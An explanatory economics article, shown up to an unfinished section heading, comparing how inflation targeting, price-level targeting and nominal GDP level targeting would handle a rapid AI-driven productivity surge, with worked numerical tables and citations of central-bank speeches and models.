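# Monetary policy regimes under a rapid AI productivity surge: inflation targeting, price-level targeting and nominal GDP level targeting compared

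## What a productivity surge does, and what central banks can aim at

A central bank uses monetary policy to steer total spending by people and firms, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. It needs a target to judge whether that rate is too high or too low. Most central banks in rich countries aim at inflation of about 2 percent a year. Some economists would prefer a target for the level of prices, and others a target for the level of total spending. In quiet years the three targets lead to much the same interest rate. They lead to different rates when output per hour of work starts to grow much faster, because the central bank then determines, intentionally or not, how much of the gain reaches people as lower prices and how much as higher money incomes.

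Kevin Warsh, chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), said in November 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) could hold growth "substantially higher than the long-run average". Meanwhile, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (2026), many of his colleagues blamed data-centre construction for faster inflation and signalled support for higher interest rates. Both views can be right, because AI may raise both what an economy can produce and what it spends, though not necessarily at the same time.

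### Productivity and unit costs

Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to produce it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes two main measures. Labour productivity is real output (the quantity of goods and services, with price changes removed) divided by hours worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) divides the same output by a wider set of inputs, which in the BLS definition can include capital, energy, materials and services as well as labour. Investment in AI can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. If a firm installs servers and each worker produces more, but the extra output is only what the servers account for, its TFP is unchanged.

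Higher productivity lowers costs by simple division. Unit labour cost is what a firm pays its workers for each unit of output:

unit labour cost = hourly pay ÷ output per hour

Unit labour costs fall whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, as the BLS points out. In the United States in the third quarter of 2025, for example, output per hour rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and unit labour costs fell by 1.9 percent, according to Treasury & Risk's *US productivity accelerates to fastest pace in two years* (2026), so hourly pay must have risen by about 3 percent. One quarter proves little, though, because the BLS (2026) later revised the productivity figure to 5.2 percent, and growth slowed sharply over the following two quarters.

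A firm whose costs have fallen can cut its prices, raise pay or keep the difference as profit. Competition pushes firms towards the first two, but slowly. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, says in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (2026) that faster productivity growth pushes inflation down until wages and prices have fully adjusted. Once pay has caught up with output per hour, unit labour costs stop falling.

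### Supply, demand and the sum that has to add up

A supply shock changes how much firms can make or what it costs them, and it moves output and prices in opposite directions. A failed harvest means less bread at a higher price, and a better oven means more bread at a lower one. A demand shock changes how much people want to spend, and it moves output and prices in the same direction. Demand shocks are easier for a central bank to handle because returning spending to normal corrects both output and prices. A central bank cannot undo a supply shock and can only decide where its effects fall.

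Real episodes mix supply and demand effects. In the speech *Economic outlook and supply-side (dis)inflation dynamics*, Fed vice chair Jefferson (2026) attributes the June 2022 peak in US inflation, 7.2 percent, to broken supply chains, costly commodities and shifts in demand that were partly due to government and central-bank support. A productivity surge also affects both supply and demand. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of…*, St. Louis Fed president Alberto Musalem (2026) says that higher productivity directly lowers production costs, while the prospect of higher income leads people to spend and invest more, which raises wages. The demand effect is stronger the longer people expect the faster growth to last.

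Whatever the mixture, one identity holds:

P × Y = nominal GDP

P is the price level, an index of the average price of final goods and services. Y is real output. Nominal GDP (NGDP) is total spending on final output in current money. The equation is true by definition and doesn't explain how an economy works, but it limits which combinations of prices, output and spending are possible. If Y rises by 10 percent and total spending doesn't change, the price level has to fall by about 9 percent, because 1 ÷ 1.10 is roughly 0.91. To keep the price level unchanged, spending has to rise by the full 10 percent. If spending rises by less than that, the price level falls by less than 9 percent, and if spending rises by more, the price level rises.

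For modest changes, the identity also works in growth rates, so inflation plus real growth is close to nominal GDP growth. If spending grows steadily, whether prices rise or fall depends on how fast real output grows, as Jang explains in *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*. Prices fall only when real output grows faster than spending. Economists call this productivity-led deflation to distinguish it from the deflation of a slump, in which falling spending also reduces output.

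### Three targets

Under inflation targeting, the central bank aims for a set rate of inflation, usually 2 percent a year, and does not make up for past misses. In practice it also gives weight to employment; US law gives the Fed a dual mandate of maximum employment and stable prices. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin, a University of Virginia economist, calls the textbook argument for stable inflation an intellectual foundation of the inflation targets countries have adopted over roughly the past 35 years.

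Under price-level targeting, the central bank tries to keep the price index on a preset path, so it later reverses any miss. The path may rise, by 2 percent a year for instance, or stay flat.

NGDP level targeting applies the same approach to spending. The central bank keeps nominal GDP on a preset path and reverses any departure from it. If the path rises by 4 percent a year and real output usually grows by 2 percent, inflation will average about 2 percent, but the bank does not commit to an inflation rate for a year when output grows unusually fast or slowly.

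Halperin groups this last target with nominal wage targeting, which keeps average money wages on a steady path and lets the price level move. Another closely related target is the monetary economist George Selgin's productivity norm, under which prices should fall when productivity rises and rise when it falls.

The difference between a rate target and a level target shows up only after a miss. If a price index starts at 100 and inflation is 1 percent instead of the intended 2 percent, the index ends the year at 101 instead of 102. A central bank with an inflation target aims for 2 percent again the next year, which takes the index to about 103. A bank with a price-level target has to get the index to 104, where two years of 2 percent inflation would have put it, so it needs inflation of about 3 percent. A nominal GDP level target works the same way for total spending. If spending grew by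 3 percent on a 4 percent path, the bank aims for about 5 percent the next year, however that divides between prices and output. Under a rate target, small misses in the same direction can add up to a large gap over a decade, so nobody signing a ten-year contract can be sure where the price level will end.

Central bankers "look through" a shock when they let it move prices and don't change the interest rate to offset it. Jefferson took this view of the 2025 tariffs. He expected them to raise the price level once without causing lasting inflation, in part because the public still trusted the Fed to return inflation to 2 percent. A productivity gain pushes prices down instead, so looking through it means letting inflation run below target for a time. A bank with an inflation target may do this and never make up the shortfall, while one with a price-level target must later bring prices back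 up to the target path. A bank that targets the level of NGDP can accept the price change permanently, provided spending stays on its target path. Looking through suits a single jump in productivity better than a ten-year surge, when inflation would be below target year after year.

### How a central bank moves spending

A central bank sets a nominal interest rate, but borrowers and savers care about the real rate, which is the nominal rate minus the inflation they expect. Households and firms put off purchases and investment when the real rate rises, which slows spending, and bring them forward when it falls.

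A real interest rate is high or low relative to the natural rate of interest, r* ("r-star"), which is the real rate that would hold if wages and prices adjusted immediately. Policymakers often use "neutral rate" to mean nearly the same thing. A real rate restrains spending when it is above r* and stimulates spending when it is below. Nobody can observe r*. Paulson (2026), president of the Philadelphia Fed, describes its long-run version as the short-term rate that goes with full employment, 2 percent inflation, growth at potential and no shocks. Fed policymakers' median estimate of this long-run rate in March 2026 was 3.1 percent in nominal terms, or about 1.1 percent after subtracting 2 percent inflation. Faster expected growth tends to raise r*, because people who expect to be richer save less now and firms that expect better returns want to borrow more.

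The output gap is the difference between actual output and potential output, which is what the economy would produce with flexible wages and prices. A positive gap means that firms are straining their capacity and costs are rising, while a negative gap means that workers and machines are idle. A productivity surge raises potential output, so actual output can grow very fast without a gap. In a February 2026 speech, Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook warned that a rise in unemployment during an AI boom may not indicate slack, in which case lower interest rates might do little to help the unemployed without adding to inflation.

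The New Keynesian model, the standard model in central banks, ties these pieces together. In it, forward-looking households and firms face slow-moving prices or wages. Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, sets it out in two equations, which without their disturbance terms come to this:

output gap now = expected output gap next period − (1/σ) × (r − r*)

inflation now = λ × marginal cost gap + β × expected inflation next period

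Here r is the real interest rate, and a larger σ means spending responds less to it. The marginal cost gap is the real cost of producing one more unit relative to what it would be if prices were flexible. λ measures how much firms pass cost changes into prices, and β, a number between zero and one, is the weight they put on the future. Lenzu writes the marginal cost gap as cost pressure (from pay, other inputs and the strain of running near capacity) minus productivity. Inflationary pressure therefore eases whenever productivity gains outpace cost pressure, even during an expansion. Expectations enter both equations, so beliefs about AI can move spending and prices before AI raises output.

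A Taylor rule turns the same ingredients into a setting for the policy rate. The version that the economist John Taylor published in 1993 has the form

policy rate = r* + inflation + ½ × (inflation − target) + ½ × output gap

Many other versions exist. Roosevelt Institute's *What Kevin Warsh Should Consider If He Wants to Lower Interest Rates* describes one that uses an unemployment target instead of the output gap. With r* at 1 percent, inflation on its 2 percent target and no output gap, the formula gives an interest rate of 3 percent. During a productivity surge, a central bank using the formula will set its rate a point too low if it misses a one-point rise in r*, or a point too high if it mistakes a 2 percent rise in output from new capacity for overheating.

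A central bank also cannot usefully cut its interest rate below a level near zero, called the effective lower bound, because people can hold cash instead. If the rate is already zero and people expect prices to fall by 2 percent a year, the real rate is 2 percent. If r* is lower than that, the bank can no longer bring spending back with its main tool.

The choice of target matters only because some money amounts are slow to change, which economists call nominal rigidity. If every price, wage and debt adjusted immediately, output would be the same under all three targets. Halperin names four main kinds of rigidity: prices that firms seldom change, wages that employers seldom change, debts in fixed amounts of money, and information that people are slow to take in. He says no one has compared the four directly, although each has its own implications for the best target.

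### What sets an AI surge apart

The size of the surge is unusually uncertain. Williams finds that American productivity growth has alternated since the Second World War between long spells of around 3 percent a year and long spells of around 1.5 percent, so a boom like the earlier ones would add about 1.5 percentage points a year. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Monetary Policy* (Hartmann and Maver, 2025) reviews forecasts of AI's contribution over a decade that range from rather modest to quite large. Halperin and two co-authors have studied a far more extreme scenario, in which GDP grows by about 30 percent a year. Halperin doubts that this is close, since long-term interest rates would already be much higher if investors expected it, and he would call even 5 percent growth astounding. Differences between the targets that are a nuisance when growth rises by one percentage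 point would dominate economic life if it rose by ten.

The gains may also be uneven across sectors. AI could make software or legal drafting very cheap and leave haircuts and nursing much as they are. Some prices then have to fall relative to others, whatever happens to the average price level, and a central bank can influence only that average. Musalem adds an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When the fast-improving sector's output gets cheaper, workers and capital often shift towards complementary sectors that improve more slowly, which holds back economy-wide productivity growth.

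Expectations for AI have risen ahead of its measured effects. Economists use the term "news shock" for a change in expected future productivity that comes before productivity itself changes, and Musalem applies it to AI. Demand has already risen in anticipation of future supply, because firms are buying chips and electricity for data centres and shareholders made richer by the boom are spending more.

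Then there is the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers. Earlier booms raised pay along with output, at least in the end, but AI may replace workers across many tasks at once. The effect on wages follows from another identity:

average hourly wage = labour share × nominal GDP ÷ hours worked

Stabilising NGDP also stabilises money wages if the labour share and hours hold steady, but if the labour share drops, wages can fall even while total spending stays on its path. A lower labour share could also reduce r*, while faster growth pushes it up. Hartmann and Maver note that inequality tends to lower r*, and the usual explanation is that richer households save more of their income. How far the labour share might fall is an open question even at the Fed. In an August 2026 speech, Warsh asked how much of AI's surplus would go to owners of scarce assets such as chipmakers and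 energy producers, how much to businesses and consumers, and what this would mean for workers.

Supporters of the three targets can accept nearly everything so far. They disagree about which prices and wages are slow to adjust and what it costs to change them, how much and how soon expected growth raises r*, and whether falling prices do harm when rising output causes them. They also interpret the productivity booms of the 1920s and the 1990s differently and doubt one another's ability to measure prices, spending or potential output in time to act.

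## The same surge under three targets: a worked example

Suppose an economy's real output normally grows by 2 percent a year, its prices rise by 2 percent and its hours worked rise by 0.5 percent. Total spending (nominal GDP, or NGDP) then grows by about 4 percent a year. The central bank would set the same policy under an inflation target of 2 percent, a price-level path rising by 2 percent a year or an NGDP path rising by 4 percent a year. Then AI raises real growth to 5 percent a year for five years.

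The starting figures are close to American ones. Sumner (2024), in *An Effective Monetary Policy with Nominal GDP Level Targeting*, proposes a 4 percent path for the United States and puts long-run real growth there at roughly 2 percent. *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, projects that potential output will grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and by 1.8 percent after that. CBO doesn't expect inflation to reach 2 percent before 2030, so the example starts with inflation closer to target than the Fed does. The figure for hours is a round number, chosen because CBO (2026) expects the labour supply to keep growing slowly as the population ages.

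Five percent growth is far above most forecasts. In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin put the late-1990s peak at about 4 percent. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, puts the more modest estimates of AI's effect at a few percentage points of GDP over a decade. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a scenario in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to TFP growth, leaving GDP about 16 percent higher after three decades. The example here assumes a gain of that size in five years. Output per hour would have to rise by about 4.5 percent a year. It rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026).

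### When the central bank hits its target every year

With 2 percent inflation and 5 percent real growth, spending grows by 7.1 percent a year, because 1.02 × 1.05 = 1.071. If the bank instead holds spending growth at 4 percent, prices fall by about 1 percent a year, because 1.04 ÷ 1.05 is roughly 0.99. If the labour share is constant, hourly pay grows as fast as spending per hour worked. With hours growing by 0.5 percent a year, hourly pay rises by about 6.6 percent a year in the first case (1.071 ÷ 1.005) and 3.5 percent in the second (1.04 ÷ 1.005).

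| Real growth and target | Inflation, % a year | NGDP growth, % a year | Hourly money wages, % a year | Real hourly wages, % a year | Prices after five years | NGDP after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, any of the three targets | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | +10% | +22% |
| 5%, inflation target of 2% | 2.0 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | +10% | +41% |
| 5%, price-level path rising 2% a year | 2.0 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 4.5 | +10% | +41% |
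| 5%, NGDP path rising 4% a year | −1.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −5% | +22% |
| 10%, inflation target or price-level path | 2.0 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 9.5 | +10% | +78% |
| 10%, NGDP path rising 4% a year | −5.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 9.5 | −24% | +22% |

Inflation targeting and price-level targeting give the same results in this example because the central bank always hits its target. Under nominal GDP level targeting, the price level is about 14 percent lower than under the other two regimes after five years of 5 percent real growth.

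Real wages are the same under all three targets. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour when the surge begins and a basket of goods costs $30. Five years later, under the inflation target, the worker earns $41.23 and the basket costs $33.12. Under the NGDP path, the worker earns $35.60 and the basket costs $28.60. An hour's pay buys about 1.24 baskets either way. This holds only while the labour share stays constant. If all the extra income went to the owners of capital, as in the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, wages would grow more slowly under every target.

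The targets differ in whether wage growth or inflation has to change. Under the NGDP path, employers keep giving raises of about 3.5 percent a year, as they did before the surge, and prices start to fall. Under the other two targets, prices keep rising by 2 percent a year and raises have to nearly double.

Existing debts don't adjust, so the targets divide the gains differently between borrowers and lenders. Suppose the same worker has a fixed monthly loan payment of $300, which is ten hours' pay at the start. After five years it takes 7.3 hours' pay under the inflation target and 8.4 under the NGDP path. It would also have taken 8.4 hours' pay without the surge, so the NGDP path leaves the borrower's burden about where both sides would have expected it when they signed. The lender does better under the NGDP path because the $300 then buys about 5 percent more than at the start, compared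 with about 9 percent less under the inflation target.

### When nobody notices the surge for a year

A central bank is unlikely to hit its target in the first year of a surge, because it won't know the surge has begun. In May 2026, St. Louis Fed president Musalem called the evidence for a lasting rise in American productivity growth inconclusive. The figures since then are mixed. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but the gain over the whole year was a more ordinary 2.1 percent.

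Suppose that in year one the bank still believes potential output is growing by 2 percent and sets its interest rate accordingly. Spending grows by 4 percent and output by 5 percent, so prices fall by about 1 percent, and the price index goes from 100 to 99 instead of 102. From year two the bank knows about the surge and hits its target again.

| Target | Inflation, year one | Inflation, year two | NGDP growth, year two | Hourly money wages, year two | Price index after year five |
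|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation target of 2% | −1.0% | 2.0% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 107.2 |
| Price-level path rising 2% a year | −1.0% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 9.7% | 110.4 |
| NGDP path rising 4% a year | −1.0% | −1.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 95.3 |

Under the inflation target, the price level stays permanently about 3 percent below the old path. Spending growth still has to jump from 4 to 7.1 percent to bring inflation back to 2 percent while output is growing so fast.

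With a price-level target, the bank also has to make up the 3 percent shortfall in the price level. To do so within a year, it needs inflation of 5 percent and spending growth of more than 10 percent. Over two years, it needs inflation of 3.5 percent and spending growth of 8.7 percent each year. The bank would be strongly stimulating spending to correct a fall in prices caused by higher productivity. If the surge went unnoticed for a second year, the shortfall would double to about 6 percent.

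The bank with an NGDP target has nothing to correct, because spending grew by the 4 percent it was aiming for. Beckworth (2024), in *The Fed's 2024–25 Framework Review*, makes the same point with a smaller shock. In his example, a $25 trillion economy on a 4 percent path adds $1 trillion of spending every year. Normally half of that goes to higher prices and half to real growth. In a year of good supply news, a quarter goes to prices and three quarters to growth, but the bank doesn't have to know which kind of year it is in, because total spending grows by the same amount.

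This advantage disappears if spending misses its target. In another of Beckworth's examples, a shock makes nominal GDP shrink by 1 percent in a year when it should have grown by 4 percent. The bank then has to raise growth to 9.25 percent the next year, a burst much like the one in the price-level row above.

An AI boom could produce the opposite miss. Suppose that in year one firms and shareholders are so confident about AI that spending grows by 7.1 percent while output grows by 5 percent. Inflation is then exactly 2 percent, and banks with an inflation target or a price-level target have no reason to act. A bank with a 4 percent NGDP path finds spending 3 percent too high. To return to the path within a year, it has to hold spending growth to 1 percent, so prices fall by nearly 4 percent and hourly money wages rise by only 0.5 percent. Which target makes the first year more volatile therefore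 depends on whether spending surges along with output, which is a real possibility with AI.

### If real growth reached 10 percent

Few economists forecast growth of 10 percent, but some technologists do. Elon Musk has predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, as Alex Imas notes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*

At that pace, with 2 percent inflation, spending grows by 12.2 percent a year and hourly money wages by 11.6 percent. On the fixed NGDP path, money wages still grow by 3.5 percent a year, while prices fall by 5.5 percent a year and are about a quarter lower after five years. Real wages rise by 9.5 percent a year in both cases.

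Failing to notice the surge for a year also causes a larger miss. If spending grows by 4 percent while output grows by 10, the price level ends the year about 7 percent below its path. To return to the path the next year, a bank with a price-level target would need 10 percent inflation and 21 percent growth in spending. It is hard to imagine any central bank trying this, so at such growth rates a price-level target would in practice need a long recovery period or a provision for leaving the miss uncorrected.

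### If the NGDP path rises with potential growth

Sumner and Beckworth both get a 4 percent nominal GDP path by adding 2 percent inflation to potential growth of about 2 percent. If potential growth rises to 5 percent, the same calculation gives a path of about 7 percent, and the central bank has to decide whether to adopt it.

Beckworth would keep the path fixed, at least in an extreme case. In an example of his that Jang reports, artificial general intelligence, AI able to do nearly all human work, produces real growth of 6 percent a year. Beckworth would hold nominal income growth at about 4 percent and let prices fall by about 2 percent a year. In his argument to the Fed, however, he also promised that an NGDP target would deliver 2 percent inflation in the medium run. That promise depends on good and bad supply shocks cancelling out, which they don't do when five good years come in a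 row. Sumner likewise recommends a 4 percent path partly because it would keep average inflation close to 2 percent. If real growth stayed at 5 percent, a central bank could have the 4 percent path or 2 percent inflation, but not both.

Raising the nominal GDP path brings the results close to those of the other two targets. How close depends on when the bank raises the path and whether it also raises it for earlier years. The table leaves spending growth at 4 percent in the first year, when the surge went unnoticed.

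| NGDP path | Price index after five years | NGDP after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4% a year | 95.3 | 121.7 |
| Estimate of potential growth rises by one point a year, from 2% to 5% | 104.2 | 132.9 |
| Path rises by 7.1% a year from year two | 107.2 | 136.8 |
| Path rises by 7.1% a year, backdated to year one | 110.4 | 140.9 |

The third row gives the same result as inflation targeting after a surprise. The bank starts a new path from the current level of spending, so it does not reverse the first year's fall in prices. In the last row, the bank decides that spending should have grown by 7.1 percent from the beginning and makes up the difference, which is equivalent to price-level targeting. A bank that raises its estimate slowly ends up between these two results.

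A bank that raises the path's growth rate also has to lower it again when the surge ends. If real growth drops back to 2 percent and the bank keeps the path growing at 7.1 percent, inflation rises to 5 percent. On the fixed path, inflation returns to 2 percent.

In *Inflation Targeting vs nGDP Targeting*, the blogger markthegraph uses Australian data to argue that a fixed path is the worse choice. He starts in 1993 with a path for nominal GDP per person that rises by 4.2 percent a year (2.5 percent inflation plus 1.7 percent real growth). Actual spending ran above this path for almost the whole period to 2025, so a central bank following it would have judged its policy too loose for most of three decades. A path that rose by 5.25 percent a year until the 2008 financial crisis and by 3.25 percent afterwards fits the data almost perfectly up to the pandemic. But to follow that path, the bank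 would have needed to recognise the productivity slowdown soon after it began. He also objects that a bank that keeps revising its path is no longer committed to much.

His charge that the fixed path gives absurd advice is convincing only if inflation should have been 2.5 percent throughout. On his growth figures, a bank that kept spending per person growing by 4.2 percent would have had inflation of about 1.5 percent when growth was fast and about 3.5 percent when it was slow. Someone who accepts Selgin's productivity norm would want inflation to move in that direction. The Australian case does show that an NGDP path depends on an assumption about productivity, and that when the assumption is wrong, the bank must either accept the consequences or revise the path.

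### What the arithmetic leaves out

These calculations all assume that real output grows at the same rate whatever the central bank does, which is why real wages come out equal. That assumption no longer holds once some prices, wages or debts are slow to change. If employers in shrinking occupations can't cut nominal pay, average raises of 3.5 percent leave them less room to lower relative pay than raises of 6.6 percent, and some of their workers may lose their jobs instead. If firms set pay and prices a year ahead, a jump in spending growth from 4 to 10 percent may lead to overtime and shortages before it brings the price index back to its path. The identities can't be used to estimate how large these effects would be.

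## The case for inflation targeting

To rank the three targets, economists need a model of how slow-moving prices cause harm. In the simplest New Keynesian model, with one sector, sticky prices and flexible wages, the best response to a productivity surge is to keep inflation steady. Supporters of inflation targeting also make the practical argument that people already know the 2 percent target and expect central banks to meet it.

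### Steady prices and full capacity

The model uses Calvo pricing, the assumption that each firm may change its price only at random moments. When the price level moves, some firms adjust and the rest can't, so firms with the same costs charge different prices. Customers buy too much from the cheap firms and too little from the dear ones, and the economy gets less out of the same work. An output gap does harm as well, because people work less than they would like in a slump and more than they would like in an overheated boom. Svensson (2010), in *Inflation Targeting*, describes central banks' aims with a formula that counts both losses:

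loss = (inflation − target)² + weight × (output gap)²

The loss from missing the inflation target rises with the square of the miss, so a two-point miss does four times as much harm as a one-point miss. In the textbook model, the target is zero inflation because no firm is then stuck with an outdated price.

Whether a bank can avoid both losses at once depends on the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and the output gap. Blanchard and Galí (2005), in *Real Wage Rigidities and the New Keynesian Model*, derive it for Calvo pricing:

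inflation now = β × expected inflation next period + κ × output gap

The size of κ depends on how sticky prices are. If θ is the share of firms that can't change their price in a given quarter, cost changes pass into inflation at the rate λ = (1 − θ)(1 − βθ) ÷ θ, and κ is a multiple of λ. With θ at 0.75 and β at 0.99, λ is about 0.09. The multiple is larger when workers want much higher pay for longer hours.

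If the bank keeps inflation at zero and everyone expects it to stay there, both inflation terms in the equation are zero, so the output gap must be zero too. Productivity enters the equation only by raising potential output, so a productivity gain never forces the bank to choose between steady prices and full use of capacity.

Potential output is still below its ideal level, because firms with market power charge more than their costs and produce too little. But in this model the shortfall is a constant percentage that neither a supply shock nor the central bank can change, so monetary policy can do no better than close the output gap. Blanchard and Galí call this the "divine coincidence". They derive it for changes in the supply of a raw input such as oil and note that changes in technology would have exactly the same implications.

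Suppose a firm pays $20 an hour and each worker makes 10 units an hour, so labour costs $2 a unit. AI then raises output to 10.5 units an hour at every firm. If the central bank lets total spending rise by 5 percent, competition for workers lifts pay to $21 and the unit cost stays at $2. No firm wants to change its price, so it doesn't matter that most couldn't. If the bank holds spending constant, pay stays at about $20, the unit cost falls to about $1.90 and every firm wants to cut its price by about 5 percent. If only one in four firms can change its price each quarter, the average price is just 1.2 percent lower after three months. The same spending then buys only 1.2 percent more, although firms could make 5 percent more. Even after a year, output is about 1.5 percent below potential.

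Under inflation targeting, a central bank should therefore let spending rise as fast as capacity during an AI surge. If real growth reached 5 percent, as in the worked example, spending should grow by about 7 percent a year, and the central bank should not treat the growth itself as overheating. This does not require low interest rates, because faster expected growth probably raises r*.

The bank also does not need to know how large the surge is. If it underestimates capacity, inflation falls below target and the bank eases. markthegraph considers this the most fundamental advantage of inflation targeting, because the 2 percent target does not depend on an assumption about productivity and can stay the same when a productivity surprise shows up as real growth.

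The signal can be weak, though. In a 2014 Bank of Canada speech, *Flexible Inflation Targeting and “Good” and “Bad” Disinflation*, Tiff Macklem, now the bank's governor, gave a simple estimate that output 1 percent below potential lowers inflation by only 0.1 percentage points. Allowing for other influences raised the figure to about 0.3. On either estimate, a central bank could leave several percent of capacity idle before inflation fell clearly below target. Lenzu thinks AI could weaken the signal further if it lets firms expand output with little rise in costs.

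Blanchard and Galí mainly set out to show when the divine coincidence breaks down. If real wages are slow to catch up with productivity, labour is temporarily cheap after a gain, and a central bank that held inflation steady would push output above its efficient level. It does better to let inflation fall somewhat. The result also changes if money wages are sticky, or if firms face menu costs and productivity rises in only some sectors. In *Optimal Monetary Policy Under Menu Costs*, Caratelli and Halperin (2025) argue against inflation targeting on that last ground, but they accept that the Calvo model formally justifies it. They also accept that zero inflation is best under menu costs when a productivity shock hits every firm equally, though AI is unlikely to do so.

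### Why it helps that people believe the number

Inflation expectations are anchored when people keep expecting inflation to return to target even after it has missed. Anchoring matters because, in the Phillips curve, expected inflation directly affects current inflation. A firm that expects its competitors' prices and its own wage bill to rise by 4 percent will raise its prices now, whatever the state of demand. Svensson says that once people believe a central bank's target, much of the task of controlling inflation is already done.

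Macklem's estimates suggest that if people lost that belief and expected inflation rose by one percentage point, the bank could stop actual inflation from following only by pushing output 10 percent below potential on the low estimate, or more than 3 percent below on the high one. No central bank would willingly do the first, and the second would be a serious recession. When expectations are firm, the bank can respond mildly to shocks, which is why Svensson (2003), in *Monetary Policy and Real Stabilization*, concludes that credibility makes both inflation and the output gap less variable.

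Canada's record is one of the best arguments for inflation targeting. The country adopted a target in 1991, nine months after New Zealand became the first to do so. By 2014 the standard deviation of Canada's inflation rate had fallen by about two thirds compared with the 1970s and 1980s, according to Macklem's speech. Inflation also became less persistent, as the correlation between inflation and its own recent past fell from 0.8 in 1975–90 to 0.1 after 1995.

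The pandemic was a harder test of inflation targeting. In *Canada’s monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs* (2026), Bank of Canada deputy governor Sharon Kozicki says that inflation passed 8 percent in mid-2022, its highest level in 40 years, but surveys showed Canadians still expected it to return to 2 percent, which it did.

American inflation was also low and fairly stable in the 1990s and 2000s, before the Fed announced a numerical target in 2012, so this record doesn't prove that the target caused the improvement. It does show that a central bank can keep a promise about inflation for decades, through a financial crisis and a pandemic. Nobody has comparable experience with a target for the level of prices or of nominal GDP. By 2010 about 25 countries had adopted inflation targeting, and Svensson found that none had given it up except to join the euro. Targets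 for money growth fared much worse, because the link between money and inflation proved unreliable.

The target also makes central banks answerable to elected governments. New Zealand's 1989 law made its central bank governor responsible for hitting a published number. In Britain, the government's instructions require the Bank of England to explain itself in a public letter when inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point in either direction. If AI pushed British inflation down to 0.5 percent, the bank would have to explain why it let that happen. Canada's central bank sets interest rates independently but agrees its target with the government. Voters can check an inflation target against a monthly figure reported in the news, whereas few people know what nominal GDP is or what path it should follow.

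The 2 percent figure comes more from practice than from theory. In the textbook model, the best inflation rate is zero. Macklem defended 2 percent as a buffer that keeps weak inflation from turning into deflation, in which people might put off purchases and the real burden of their debts would grow.

### How much AI disinflation a flexible target allows

A strict inflation targeter would return inflation to 2 percent as fast as possible, whatever happened to output. Svensson, who introduced the terms "strict" and "flexible" inflation targeting in the 1990s, says that all actual central banks are flexible. They also put some weight on the output gap, and more once the public trusts the target. A flexible targeter forecasts inflation and output for several possible paths of its interest rate and chooses one on which both stabilize acceptably. Ben Bernanke, the Fed chairman who introduced the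 American target, called this approach "constrained discretion", meaning that the bank has to return inflation to target but may choose how quickly.

Canada's experience in 2014 resembles a mild AI disinflation. Inflation had been below 2 percent for 20 months and was running at about 1 percent. Weak demand explained only part of the shortfall, since the Bank of Canada's equation predicted inflation of 1.6 to 1.9 percent given the slack in the economy. Macklem attributed much of the rest to competition in retailing, where Walmart was expanding, other American chains were arriving and people were shopping online. He estimated that this competition would lower inflation by about 0.3 percentage points that year. It would lower the price level permanently but inflation only temporarily.

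Macklem called a fall in inflation "good" when it came from competition or productivity and "bad" when it came from weak demand. According to ForexLive's *Ignore disinflation, Bank of Canada’s Macklem says* (2014), he concluded that monetary policy should ignore the good kind and counteract the bad. He admitted that the two are hard to separate because measurements are uncertain, and his estimates left some of the fall unexplained.

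Kozicki's 2026 Bank of Canada speech sets limits on this patience. She advises looking through a supply shock if its effect on inflation is small or short-lived, and responding if it is large and persistent. A bank that is unsure whether the effect will fade should respond more strongly than one that is sure it will. Her main concern was shocks that raise inflation, but the same tests can apply to AI. If AI took 0.3 points off inflation for two years, a flexible targeter could wait. If it took three points off every year for five years, as in the worked example with spending growth held at 4 percent, the bank would have to make spending grow faster, or people would stop expecting 2 percent inflation.

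### Credit and asset prices in a boom

Critics of inflation targeting fear that when productivity pushes prices down, a central bank with a 2 percent target has to keep monetary policy looser than it otherwise would, and the extra spending may go into shares, property and debt. Policymakers would not see the danger in consumer price inflation, which would stay low. The critics cite the stock-market booms of the 1920s and 1990s. Central bankers also take this danger seriously. Kozicki says that easing when the economy is strong and inflation is low risks excessive household debt.

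Supporters reply that regulation is the better tool for this. The interest rate affects every borrower, so a central bank that raised it to restrain lending to data centres would also restrain house-building and hiring, and would leave output below potential. Regulators can instead require lenders to hold more capital, or limit particular kinds of loan. For this reason, Svensson wants to keep monetary policy and financial-stability policy separate. Lenzu makes the same argument about AI, warning that a central bank that mixes the two aims may achieve neither. He adds that part of the rise in AI share prices may be a reasonable response to better prospects, which a central bank should not resist. Fast spending growth also seems less worrying when incomes grow just as fast, since debt can then grow without becoming a heavier burden.

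The reply depends on effective regulation, which might fail if regulators can't see the debts they need to limit. Lenzu's own account of AI finance shows where this could happen. Between September and November 2025, the largest cloud-computing companies raised over $100 billion in new bonds. They had also committed to about $500 billion of future data-centre leases that did not yet appear on their balance sheets. Developers often borrow 80 percent of the cost of building these centres, partly from private credit funds that bank supervisors don't oversee.

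Flexible inflation targeting lets a central bank weigh other risks against its inflation target. In 2014 the Bank of Canada weighed heavy household debt against below-target inflation when it set interest rates. A central bank facing an AI boom could do the same and accept a slower return to 2 percent, although a long delay might weaken the public's trust in the target.

### Why past misses stay uncorrected

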